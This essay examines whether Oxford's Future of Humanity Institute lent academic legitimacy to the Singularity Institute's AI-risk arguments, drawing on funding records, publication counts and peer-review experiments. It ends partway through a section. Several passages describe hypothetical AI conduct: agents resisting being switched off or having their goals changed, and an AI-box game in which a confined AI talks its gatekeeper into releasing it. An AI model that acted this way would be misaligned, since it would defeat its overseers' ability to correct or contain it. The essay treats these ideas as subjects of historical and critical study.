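# Did Oxford Affiliation Lend Academic Legitimacy to the Singularity Institute's Arguments?

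## The two institutes and the ideas they shared

The Singularity Institute (SI) was a small American charity whose staff argued that machines more intelligent than people could be catastrophic unless their designers gave them the right goals. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford whose researchers came to argue much the same. Between about 2008 and 2014 the two shared authors, associates and a website. One account gives Oxford much of the credit for making this worry respectable, because its name led scholars and donors to look at SI's ideas. The journalist Tom Ough (2025) comes close to this view in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*. He writes that co-authorship with FHI's director "symbolised" the entry into academia of the unorthodox ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, SI's co-founder. This is a weaker claim than saying that the Oxford connection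 caused that entry. To judge the stronger claim, we need to know what the two institutes were and where the ideas came from.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky, who had quit high school to teach himself, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SI) in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. A "singularity" here is a point at which technological progress becomes so fast that machines far beyond human intelligence arrive within a short time. According to MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, SI's name since 2013), the founders at first wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky realised only over the next three years that getting such a system to share human values would be a problem. The change must have begun early, because Yudkowsky already listed "goal architectures for benevolence" among SI's subjects in a 2001 Foresight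 Institute notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

The tax status made SI a public charity, so American donors could deduct their gifts. It had no university backing. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Tyler Emerson as executive director from 2004 to 2009, Michael Vassar as president from 2009 to 2012, and Luke Muehlhauser as executive director from November 2011. Yudkowsky stayed on as a researcher throughout.

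SI's budget was modest. According to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a digest of the charity's tax filings, SI took in $914,898 and spent $644,669 in 2010, took in $946,356 and spent $955,744 in 2011, and took in $1.63 million and spent $1.31 million in 2012. Its payroll suggests a staff of a handful of people. In 2010 it paid its executives $201,200 and reported no other salaries, and in 2012 it paid executives about $240,000 and other staff a total of about $189,000.

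A few rich supporters paid much of SI's costs. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of SI's filings up to 2009, reports that three men gave a total of $323,000 in 2007, with the investor Peter Thiel giving the most. The filings also record a theft of $118,803 in 2009. SI's most visible activity was the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on future technology that began at Stanford in 2006 and later charged for admission. SI also started LessWrong, an online forum on rationality, in 2009.

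By the time SI changed its name, its leaders were thinking about how the charity looked to academics. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Summit, and SI agreed to find another name to avoid confusion. MIRI (2013) explained the choice partly by market research, in which researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The announcement cited the plain names of university laboratories as a model. MIRI went on to concentrate on mathematical research into AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend. It has since grown pessimistic about that work and now campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. It spent $6.5 million in 2024.

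### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 and directed it until it closed. James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, had just given Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for a few FHI researchers for three years. FHI belonged to the university's Faculty of Philosophy and was set up to study large questions about humanity's future, including the risk of extinction.

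Anders Sandberg, one of the first people Bostrom hired, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years. Martin's school at Oxford gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, a little under £200,000 a year, and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. SI's revenue in 2010 was roughly three times FHI's annual income from Martin, at that year's exchange rates. The comparison is rough because FHI also had some private donations and, until 2008, a share in a European Union project. Still, SI was probably not the poorer of the two institutes in these years.

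FHI was part of a university and had the obligations that go with it. Sandberg remembers strong pressure to produce papers that other academics would recognise as such, and appointment panels on which faculty members from outside FHI had to be satisfied with the candidates. He counts 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, and concedes that the researchers may have written a fair number of them to fulfil grants. He describes all this as a complaint, but an outsider could reasonably take the Oxford name to stand partly for those constraints.

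FHI was slow to focus on AI. Its first large project concerned the ethics of human enhancement, the use of drugs or technology to improve people's abilities. Sandberg writes that members had talked about AI risk for years, but that it was not a core part of their academic research until Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. By then, SI had been working on the subject for a decade.

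FHI grew after Bostrom's book appeared in 2014. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funded MIRI, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and its staff reached about 40. The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

### SI's argument, step by step

In an undated statement of its purpose, the Singularity Institute made its case in three sentences. Machines surpass people in new domains every year; once they surpass people at designing AI, they could quickly make themselves vastly more intelligent; and if they have stable, beneficial goals, the result could be unprecedented well-being. The statement doesn't cover what happens if they lack such goals. The full argument has six steps.

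1. Machines will in time outdo people at nearly everything, including the design of AI. The argument needs no date for this.
2. An AI that designs AI better than people do can improve itself, or build a better successor, which can then do the same. The hypothesised result is an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in machine intelligence.
3. A system that far ahead would be extremely hard to stop. It could out-plan its opponents and invent technology they lacked, so its goal, whatever that happened to be, would largely settle what came next.
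4. High intelligence does not bring good values with it. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal.
5. Most final goals would still make such a system dangerous. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. People use resources, and people can switch machines off.
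6. The designers must therefore settle the goals in advance and get them right. *Friendly AI* was SI's name for a highly capable AI whose designers have done so.

The standard illustration is from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It bears no malice toward anyone, but it turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

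The same paper has an argument for why the goals have to be right at the start. Suppose that an agent's top goal is X. It judges every option by how far it serves X, including the option of changing its top goal to Y. An agent that wants Y will do less for X, so it refuses the change. Bostrom drew the hopeful conclusion that a superintelligence that starts out friendly would not deliberately stop being so. The same reasoning applies to a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, so its designers could not count on correcting their mistake afterwards.

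Novelists saw long before SI that writing down a good goal is harder than it sounds. The historical survey *AI Risk & Opportunity* cites Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist.

A sceptic can dispute the argument at several points. Step 2 assumes that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, allowed that returns might diminish once researchers had picked "the low-hanging fruits", and saw no clear way to predict whether they would. Step 3 depends on step 2, because a slow rise would give other people and other machines time to react. Step 4 establishes only that bad goals are possible, and the argument needs step 5 and the difficulty of specifying values to get from "possible" to "probable".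 The list also leaves unstated the premise that the machine would be an agent with its own plans rather than a device that answers questions. Bostrom asserted this in both papers with little argument.

Two of the terms in the list came after SI's argument. Sandberg credits FHI with "formalizing" discussions already under way among people worried about AI, and gives the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses as examples, with a 2012 paper by Bostrom as the main source. The now familiar vocabulary for SI's argument therefore comes partly from Oxford.

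### A common origin

Bostrom and Yudkowsky knew each other's work well before either had an institute. Both belonged to the Extropians, which *A double feature on the Extropians* describes as an online group of libertarian, techno-optimist transhumanists active in the 1990s. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically extend human abilities and lifespans. Other members included Sandberg, the economist Robin Hanson, who later became an FHI research associate, and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who joined FHI in 2011. Ough reports that Yudkowsky and Bostrom often corresponded. In August 1998, in *FAQ*, Bostrom defined superintelligence on the group's mailing list as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky sent the same list his "Plan to Singularity". SI sponsored the 2004 and 2005 conferences of the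 World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded in 1998.

FHI's agreement with SI was not a very independent check on SI's conclusions, because some of the same people had been discussing the same ideas on one mailing list. An outsider who saw a Californian charity and an Oxford institute reach similar conclusions might still have taken their agreement as independent support.

It also makes "SI's ideas" an imprecise phrase, since Bostrom was publishing on the subject before SI existed. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated that matching a human brain would take between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and argued that such hardware would probably exist within the first quarter of the twenty-first century. He expected a feedback loop to follow, with AIs helping to build better AIs. (In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance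 of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50 per cent.) The paper therefore contains steps 1 and 2 of the argument. His only comment on whether programmers could guarantee that such machines would be harmless was that the topic was contentious.

By 2003, when Bostrom held a postdoctoral post at Oxford, he had most of the remaining ideas, some of them from Yudkowsky. *Ethical Issues*, six pages in an edited volume, cites Yudkowsky twice, once for the claim that a superintelligence's top goal should be "friendliness" and once for the claim that a confined AI might talk its way out. The evidence for the second claim was two games in 2002 in which Yudkowsky played the AI and a volunteer played its gatekeeper. Both times the volunteer let the AI out. Bostrom called this evidence preliminary, which is fair for two games. The citations matter more here than the games, because a paper with an Oxford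 address was pointing readers to Yudkowsky's work two years before FHI opened.

The academic journal *Futures* gave Bostrom a larger audience in the same year. It printed *When Machines Outsmart Humans* with responses from five commentators, and Bostrom answered them in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. Ellen Jenkins objected that he had confused progress on AI's modest aims with progress on its grand ones. Steve Fuller was willing to grant that the machines could be built but doubted that they would matter much unless ordinary people had access to them. Jerry Ravetz thought that experience with malfunctioning IT systems would cure anyone of the fantasy. Rakesh Kapoor found the whole prospect undesirable and remarked on Bostrom's part in the transhumanist movement, while Graham Molitor seems to have accepted the main contentions. Bostrom got this serious, if mixed, hearing without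 FHI. But the article defends steps 1 and 2 and says little about how to make an AI safe, which was SI's specialty.

### Chronology, 2005 to 2014

The dates below come mainly from Timelines for SI and from Sandberg for FHI.

| Year | SI | FHI |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Moves from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area | Bostrom founds the institute |
| 2006 | Holds the first Singularity Summit; Thiel joins its board of advisers | Helps start the group blog *Overcoming Bias* |
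| 2008 | Yudkowsky debates the intelligence explosion with Hanson | Holds a conference on global catastrophic risks, with Yudkowsky among the speakers |
| 2009 | Starts LessWrong; Vassar becomes president | Bostrom begins the book that turns into *Superintelligence* |
| 2011 | Talks to the charity evaluator GiveWell; Muehlhauser becomes executive director | Holds its first conference on AI |
| 2012 | GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky explains why he will not recommend SI; SI sells the Summit | Hosts a second AI conference, alongside a research meeting on artificial general intelligence |
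| 2013 | Becomes MIRI and turns to mathematical research | Hosts a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI |
| 2014 | Spends just under $950,000 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |

Did the Oxford name lead outsiders to take SI's arguments more seriously than they would have based on the arguments themselves and SI's own record?

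## What it means for a university to lend an idea legitimacy

Universities seldom take a position on their researchers' theories. They hire people, give some of them titles, and let them print the university's address under their names. If SI's ideas gained credibility from Oxford, it was because readers drew conclusions from those hires, titles and addresses. Legitimacy in this sense describes how an idea's audience regards it.

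### Legitimacy, endorsement, support and association

An idea has *academic legitimacy* when scholars and those who rely on them accept that it deserves serious examination, whether or not it is true. Bostrom's 2003 article in *Futures* had some legitimacy because the journal treated it as worth discussing, even though several commentators thought he was badly wrong.

*Endorsement* means stating on record that one accepts a particular claim. Bostrom endorsed one of Yudkowsky's claims when he wrote, also in 2003, that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness. In doing so, he did not endorse SI, its plans or anything else Yudkowsky had written.

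*Evidential support* is a relation between a claim and the facts, and a person's job title doesn't affect it. Bostrom cited two games in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI. Bostrom's Oxford affiliation could bring the games to more readers' attention without making them better evidence.

*Association* is a visible connection with a respected name. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008, which put his name on a programme beside Oxford's. This didn't require anyone at Oxford to accept any of his claims.

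A careless reader can see an association, assume that an endorsement lies behind it, and count the endorsement as support. The claim about SI is that something like this happened often enough to get its ideas heard. That claim is neutral on whether AI is dangerous. Someone can think SI was right and still accept that Oxford's name got it heard, or think SI was wrong and still hold that it won its hearing fairly, by argument.

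### Who makes the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that SI had an argument few scholars would have read, from a self-taught author at a charity with a strange name. An Oxford philosopher restated the argument, wrote with SI's staff and shared associates with them. On this account, scholars and donors who would have ignored the argument had it come from California read it because of Oxford, and believed more than it justified.

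Nobody seems to have published exactly this claim. The closest version is probably in a University of Antwerp working paper. *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023) calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, often by explicit calculation, how to do the most good. Gleiberman writes that by the late 1990s some transhumanists wanted to get away from the Extropians' libertarian politics and set up their own organisations. She lists FHI and the World Transhumanist Association among these. The transhumanists' goal was to turn a subject then left to "internet cranks and science fiction junkies" into a serious one for academics and policymakers.

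This is a claim about what the founders wanted, and it concerns transhumanism as a whole. Gleiberman discusses SI mainly in connection with its early fundraising, including a 2002 appeal in which SI asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. The evidence for the founders' goal is also thin for FHI, because the Bostrom interview that Gleiberman cites is from 2004, a year before FHI existed.

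Most of her explanation has little to do with Oxford. She thinks that transhumanists got people to listen by shifting their message from the promise of new technologies to their safety. She traces this shift partly to a 2002 strategy paper in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised the movement to stress safety and fairness. She adds that people began to say "intelligence explosion" and "artificial general intelligence" instead of "the Singularity" to get some distance from its fringe associations. If she is right, some of the legitimacy attributed to Oxford came from a change of message and vocabulary.

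The best-known critics of this circle say surprisingly little about Oxford. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven connected ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents their 2024 *First Monday* paper as an answer to why companies want to build artificial general intelligence. According to Globaia's digest of the paper, longtermism began at Oxford in the late 2010s. The digest lists FHI under transhumanism and longtermism, and SI under singularitarianism and, by its later name, under rationalism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public discussion of the same work, a speaker described Bostrom as an Oxford philosopher with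 very close ties to rationalists and effective altruists.

These are claims about membership and descent. They fit the metaphor of lending a little awkwardly, because lending needs two parties and Gebru and Torres put both institutes inside one movement. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan doubts that the grouping is informative, asking whether the label "actually tell[s] us anything". If it doesn't, a place on the list is poor evidence about either institute.

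In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors (2024) give universities a small part in their account of influence. They describe a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They credit its recent move into the mainstream partly to money that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022. Their abstract and introduction do not mention Oxford. The closest they come is imagining an American student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus society. Most of what they describe happened after 2014, so their account could be correct and still not explain much about how SI first got a hearing.

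Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built "their own intellectual ecosystem" and left academia's baggage behind, perhaps along with some of its strengths. A field that did this can't have depended entirely on academic standing, though it might still have needed some at the start.

The science journalist Adam Becker visited Oxford for his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. Del Río Rodríguez (2025), in *More Everything Forever—a new book critique of EA*, a chapter summary by an unsympathetic reader, reports that Becker portrays Trajan House, where FHI and several effective altruist organisations had offices, as a cross between an academic centre and a start-up. The chapter's examples of the movement's clout are Open Philanthropy's money, people in Washington policy institutes and contacts in British politics. In an interview with Hendrix (2025),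 in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, Becker says that these ideas give technology leaders "moral absolution". This claim is about how the ideas make rich people respectable, which is a separate question from how the ideas became respectable themselves.

The critics offer a motive, a genealogy and some rival explanations. Ough's remark about co-authorship and insiders' statements that Oxford brought credibility bear more directly on whether the affiliation lent legitimacy. The claim that it did so for SI's arguments has to be inferred from such evidence.

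### The four premises

The claim needs four premises, and an observation could count against any of them.

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| SI lacked academic standing of its own | Scholars outside its circle published, cited or invited SI's staff before the Oxford ties existed, or for reasons that had nothing to do with them |
| The ties attached Oxford's name to SI's ideas | Outsiders could not see the ties, or the ties concerned subjects other than SI's argument |
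| The ideas passed through Oxford unrevised | Oxford researchers dropped, weakened or replaced steps of the argument in print |
| Outsiders believed more because of Oxford | People who knew about the ties remained unmoved, or people who changed their minds did so at another time and for other reasons |

One of the premises could be false without making the whole claim false. If SI already had some standing, Oxford could still have added to it, though the words "could not have won alone" would have to be cut. But if outsiders never saw the ties, the whole claim would be false, because people can't draw a conclusion from a connection they don't know about.

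The complaint that Oxford lent SI's argument legitimacy depends mainly on the premise about revision. Scholars often take a rough idea from outside the university, test it, discard part of it and publish the rest. Any credibility the idea gains this way comes from the testing. If FHI did this, outsiders who took Bostrom's version seriously were responding at least partly to work done at Oxford, and SI's earlier version would matter only as intellectual history. If FHI merely republished SI's argument under Oxford's name, the complaint is much stronger.

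The premise about outsiders' beliefs is probably the hardest to test, because it concerns what people would have thought if Oxford had not been involved, and people are bad at identifying their own reasons. Few donors would volunteer that the Oxford affiliation had swayed them, and some may not know that it did. A donor's statement that Oxford mattered is therefore stronger evidence than a donor's failure to mention it.

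### What experiments on prestige have found

Researchers have tested papers with and without certain names attached, and the results make it plausible that names matter. Nobody ran such an experiment on SI's papers and Oxford's name.

For *Peer-Review Practices of Psychological Journals* (1982), the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 published articles by researchers at prestigious American departments, each from a different well-regarded journal. They replaced the authors' names and departments with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and resubmitted each article to the journal that had printed it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed, which left nine articles to be reviewed as if new. The journals rejected eight of them. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication, many citing "serious methodological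 flaws".

The result is striking, and the invented centre sounds rather like the Singularity Institute, but Peters and Ceci had no control group. They did not resubmit any articles under the original names, so they could not separate the loss of prestige from the ordinary inconsistency of reviewers. These journals rejected about 80 per cent of submissions. If they had done so at random, they would have rejected at least eight of the nine articles about 44 per cent of the time. One would hope that articles already published once would do better than that. Still, the experiment may be better evidence that reviewers are unreliable than that they favour famous departments.

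*Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review*, by Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin (2017), had the control that Peters and Ceci lacked. At a computer science conference that received about 500 papers and accepted 15.6 per cent, four committee members reviewed each paper. Two could see the authors' names and affiliations and two could not, which allowed a comparison of verdicts on the same paper. Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors (odds 1.63 times as high), top universities (1.58 times) and top companies (2.10 times). For a paper from a top university, this would raise a 30 per cent chance of a reviewer's recommendation to about 40 per cent.

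The names also affected which papers reviewers chose to read. Committee members bid for papers before reviewing them, and those who could see the authors' names bid for 22 per cent fewer papers and favoured papers from top universities and companies. This may matter more for the SI question than the effect on verdicts, since legitimacy in the sense used here begins when someone decides that a paper is worth reading.

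The largest effect appears in *Nobel and Novice* (2022), by Jürgen Huber and colleagues, who invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known research associate. They varied whether the manuscript named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither. Twenty-three per cent of reviewers recommended rejection when they saw only Smith's name, compared with 48 per cent when they saw no name and 65 per cent when they saw only Inoua's. Researchers were also more willing to review the paper when the invitation named Smith.

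The pairing of a respected author with an obscure one resembles that of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, with two important differences. Smith's Nobel prize is a much stronger signal than an Oxford post, so the gap of 25 percentage points between his name and no name is best treated as an upper limit for our case. Huber's team also showed reviewers only one name at a time, whereas readers of a paper by Bostrom and Yudkowsky saw both, so the experiment doesn't show whether the known name would have helped the unknown one or been hurt by it.

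In all three experiments, specialists judged conventional work in their own fields and had to decide whether to publish it. A donor deciding whether to believe that AI could be catastrophic knows less, which might increase the influence of a prestigious name, but can take months and ask other people, which might reduce it. None of the experiments put a prestigious name on a thesis that most readers thought outlandish. Such a thesis may lower some readers' opinion of the name instead of gaining credibility from it. The experiments do establish that a prestigious name can make experts judge a paper more favorably, even with the full text in front of them. Only evidence about SI can show how large the effect was in its case.

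### When an affiliation is a good reason to trust someone

This may not all be bias. A reviewer who thinks better of a paper because of its author might be a snob, or might be making a sensible guess about quality. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who can't judge a subject directly could have good reason to believe one supposed expert over another. He distinguishes real experts, who know many truths in a field and can use them to answer new questions, from "reputational" experts, whom people widely believe to be experts whether or not they are.

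Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that the experts give
- the agreement of other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

An Oxford post is a credential. According to Goldman, credentials carry weight because established authorities grant them to people who have mastered the methods and facts that the authorities consider fundamental to their discipline. But he notes that credentials are a form of what the philosopher Philip Kitcher called "unearned authority".

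Bostrom's Oxford affiliation could lend more legitimacy to some parts of SI's argument than to others. He worked in a philosophy faculty, and some steps of the argument are philosophical. A good philosopher's opinion is worth having on whether high intelligence could be combined with any goal. But whether each improvement in AI would make the next one easier is a question about technology, and a philosophy appointment is weak evidence that someone can answer it. There was also no established body of authorities on the subject as a whole. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* points out that when FHI's staff began to publish on the gravest dangers to humanity, the topic was not yet an academic discipline.

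FHI's aims weaken the credential a little further. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Final Report* describes an attempt to shield its researchers from "ordinary academic pressures". That may well have been good for their work, but an outsider who trusts a university because of those pressures should trust it somewhat less where an institute has removed them. Sandberg's complaints show that FHI did not remove all of them.

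A donor who read SI's arguments would still have needed credentials, to some extent, to decide whom to believe. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* when a novice cannot check it, and he observes that some esoteric statements are easy to understand. Much of SI's case is like this. The idea of a machine that improves itself is easy to follow, but hardly anyone can say how fast it would improve.

Goldman suggests that if one party to a debate answers every objection and the other does not, a novice can take that as indirect, inconclusive evidence that the first knows more. A donor could have applied this test to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson without any help from Oxford. Track records would have been little use, because the main predictions concerned machines that nobody had built. SI also depended on gifts from people who shared its worries, which gave it an interest in keeping them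 worried. That is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake, though it doesn't make SI's argument wrong.

That leaves the agreement of other experts, where Goldman's warning applies most directly to SI and FHI. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add nothing to the guru's own word, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind these examples is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. One exception would be a follower who carefully compared ten gurus before choosing one. The choice would be some evidence in the guru's favour, even if the follower never thought independently afterwards.

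Neil Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* for dropping the problem that Goldman set, though he too starts from the fact that nobody has time to become an expert in more than a few fields. Donors in 2010 could not drop it, because they had to decide where to send their money. On Goldman's criteria, it seems fair to me for a donor to treat an Oxford affiliation as a good reason to read a paper on AI risk, but a rather weak reason to accept its conclusion.

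### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on whether the two authors already agreed. All the numbers here are invented.

A donor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that SI's argument deserves serious examination, which is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The donor then learns that an Oxford philosopher has co-written a paper with someone at SI. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the joint paper if the argument deserves examination ÷ chance of the joint paper if it doesn't)

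Suppose first that the philosopher came to the argument as a stranger and judged it on its merits. Strangers seldom write papers together, so say the chance of a joint paper is 30 per cent if the argument is good and 3 per cent if it is poor. The paper is then 10 times as likely if the argument is good, which raises the donor's odds that it is good from 1:9 to 10:9, or from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent.

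Suppose instead that the philosopher had shared SI's view for years. Allies often write together whether or not their argument is any good. A philosopher with a reputation to protect might still hesitate over a really bad argument, so say the chance of co-writing the paper is 60 per cent if the argument is good and 40 per cent if it is bad. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the donor's confidence in the argument should rise only from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent.

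| What the donor assumes about the philosopher | Chance of joint paper if argument deserves examination | Chance if it doesn't | Donor's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came to the argument as a stranger | 30% | 3% | 53% |
| Already shared the view | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| Either, with equal probability | 45% | 21.5% | 19% |

A donor who mistakes an allied philosopher for a stranger ends up about 38 percentage points too confident. That excess is, in this example, the legitimacy that Oxford's name lends without good reason. In the extreme case, Goldman's guru, a follower would sign the paper whatever its quality, so the ratio of the two chances is 1 and the donor's confidence should stay at 10 per cent.

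The last row of the table is for a donor who doesn't know whether the philosopher was a stranger or an ally. The figure is 19 per cent, well below the midpoint between 53 per cent for a stranger and 14 per cent for an ally, because the joint paper is evidence about the relationship. Allies write together far more often than strangers do, so on these numbers the donor should be about 88 per cent sure that the two were allies, and should have been cautious even without knowing their history.

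The real case reflects better on Oxford than the example does in one respect. Agreement between two people before they write together is a problem only if they share their reasons or sources. Bostrom did not need SI to persuade him of the AI feedback loop, but he cited Yudkowsky on friendliness. A well-informed donor would therefore have given his agreement more weight on the intelligence explosion than on Friendly AI, and discounted both a little because of the shared mailing list.

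## How much academic standing the Singularity Institute had of its own

The first premise is that SI lacked academic standing of its own. Its publication record is the natural place to start.

### What the two institutes published

*SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* is the most useful comparison. In it, Kaj Sotala (2011), a donor, tried to work out which institute would make better use of his money. He took FHI's figures from its own achievement report and most of SI's from its blog, and looked up citations on Google Scholar.

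| | FHI | SI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 journal articles that FHI highlighted | 15, including talks and working papers |
| Citations of those papers | 59 | 1 |
| Chapters in academic books | 34 | No separate count |
| Lectures and conference talks | 95 | No count, but far fewer |
| Income | About $711,000 in the year to autumn 2009 | $426,000 in 2008, $628,000 in 2009 |

Most of the wide gap in citations comes from one paper on cognitive enhancement, which had 39 of FHI's 59 citations. It had longer to be cited because Bostrom had posted a draft on his website in 2006. The other 21 articles had 20 citations in total. Sotala also credited FHI with 15 citations for its 2008 *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap*, which is about copying the workings of a brain into a computer. Of FHI's better-cited works, this was the closest to SI's subject.

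FHI therefore had some academic standing by 2010, mainly from its work on human enhancement. An outsider who trusted FHI about AI because of that work was relying on a reputation earned in a different field.

Sotala cautioned that Google Scholar counts self-citations and some pages that it probably shouldn't, and that few people had had time to cite a paper published in 2010. He also warned that an institute with three times the money ought to achieve three times as much. But neither money nor staff numbers can explain much of the gap. The two incomes were close, with FHI slightly ahead in 2009, though its total is a reader's rough estimate from its annual report. The staffs were also close in size, since SI paid three people in 2008 and 2009 and FHI had only two researchers for half of the period.

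A better explanation is that SI's staff spent their time on other things. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a series of blog essays totaling about a million words, which Sotala thought might matter more than all the papers from both institutes. LessWrong had received more than a million visitors by the end of 2010. This did little for SI's academic standing, because scholars rarely cite blogs. Sotala concluded that FHI's record looked "a lot more impressive overall", but that FHI was less focused on AI.

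An SI employee made a similar point in a comment under Sotala's post, writing that FHI could "add great credibility and funding" to work on existential risk because it was part of Oxford, while SI was freer to do unusual things.

### Why SI published so little

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and others from SI. According to Karnofsky's notes, they told him that two of their researchers, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications "wherever they might fit". The purpose was to improve SI's prestige and its engagement with other intellectuals. They also said that they were working to gain "more prestigious affiliations". (The two biggest supporters they named were businessmen.)

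SI's staff evidently thought the institute lacked prestige and hoped to gain some by association. Oxford does not appear in the notes, however, so the notes are not evidence that SI looked to FHI for that prestige.

Murray and his colleagues gave Karnofsky two reasons for their thin record. One was that SI kept changing direction. For instance, Yudkowsky began creating a programming language called Flare, then decided it solved the wrong problem. The other reason was secrecy, because SI wanted someone to build a friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one, and publishing knowledge that would help people build AI in general might work against that goal. Secrecy could explain a lack of technical results, but hardly a lack of philosophical papers. It also weakened SI's position with academics, who couldn't tell whether it was making progress it hadn't published.

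The plan to publish led to at least one paper within the year. SI's staff had told Karnofsky they were aiming for a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, and its proceedings include *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, a six-page paper by Yudkowsky.

Late in 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, SI's new executive director, invited questions on LessWrong. A reader named quartz told him that essentially no academics believed SI was doing high-quality research. Yudkowsky had recently said that most of what one needs to know to build Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AI in general. Quartz argued that if that was true, ordinary AI researchers should have been able to recognise good work from SI, but they hadn't done so.

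A defender of SI conceded in the same discussion that it had nobody with a PhD on its staff, but pointed to some academic recognition of its work. The defender said that the philosopher David Chalmers had called SI's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, a major advance, and that another philosopher, Evan Williams, had named John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as the three inspirations for his dissertation. These few examples are second-hand reports from SI's own side.

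In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser said that SI's lack of journal papers had once been his largest concern about it. In March 2011, before he joined, he had urged SI to publish in mainstream journals, partly because some donors would take it more seriously. Within weeks he had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and changed his mind. He argued that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts or Bostrom's drafts than read the journals, and that much of the work on a journal article is polishing it after it has been accepted. He added that journals take between four months and two years to print anything, and that their reviewers dislike ideas that sound weird.

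Most of these reasons explain why SI chose not to publish in journals. Only the remark about reviewers suggests that it was unable to, and Muehlhauser gave no example of a rejected paper. He also said SI had too few researchers to write the 30 to 40 papers he estimated were "just waiting to be written."

Muehlhauser's answer deals with journals better than with quality. When quartz explained that the real wish was for a rigorous textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI, Muehlhauser agreed that research would have to increase and appealed for help. He did not name any academics who admired what SI had already done. He said prestige was useful for drawing attention to neglected topics, and cited FHI as an example of people whose work he was glad to see. He seems to have been content to let Oxford's researchers win the prestige while SI worked on the problem.

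### David Chalmers and the Singularity Summits

Chalmers's interest is the main evidence that SI could win a hearing without Oxford. He was a philosopher at the Australian National University, well known for his work on consciousness. He had thought about the intelligence explosion since the early 1990s, and he first came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, before either institute existed. He returned to the subject because he was invited to speak at SI's 2009 Singularity Summit in New York.

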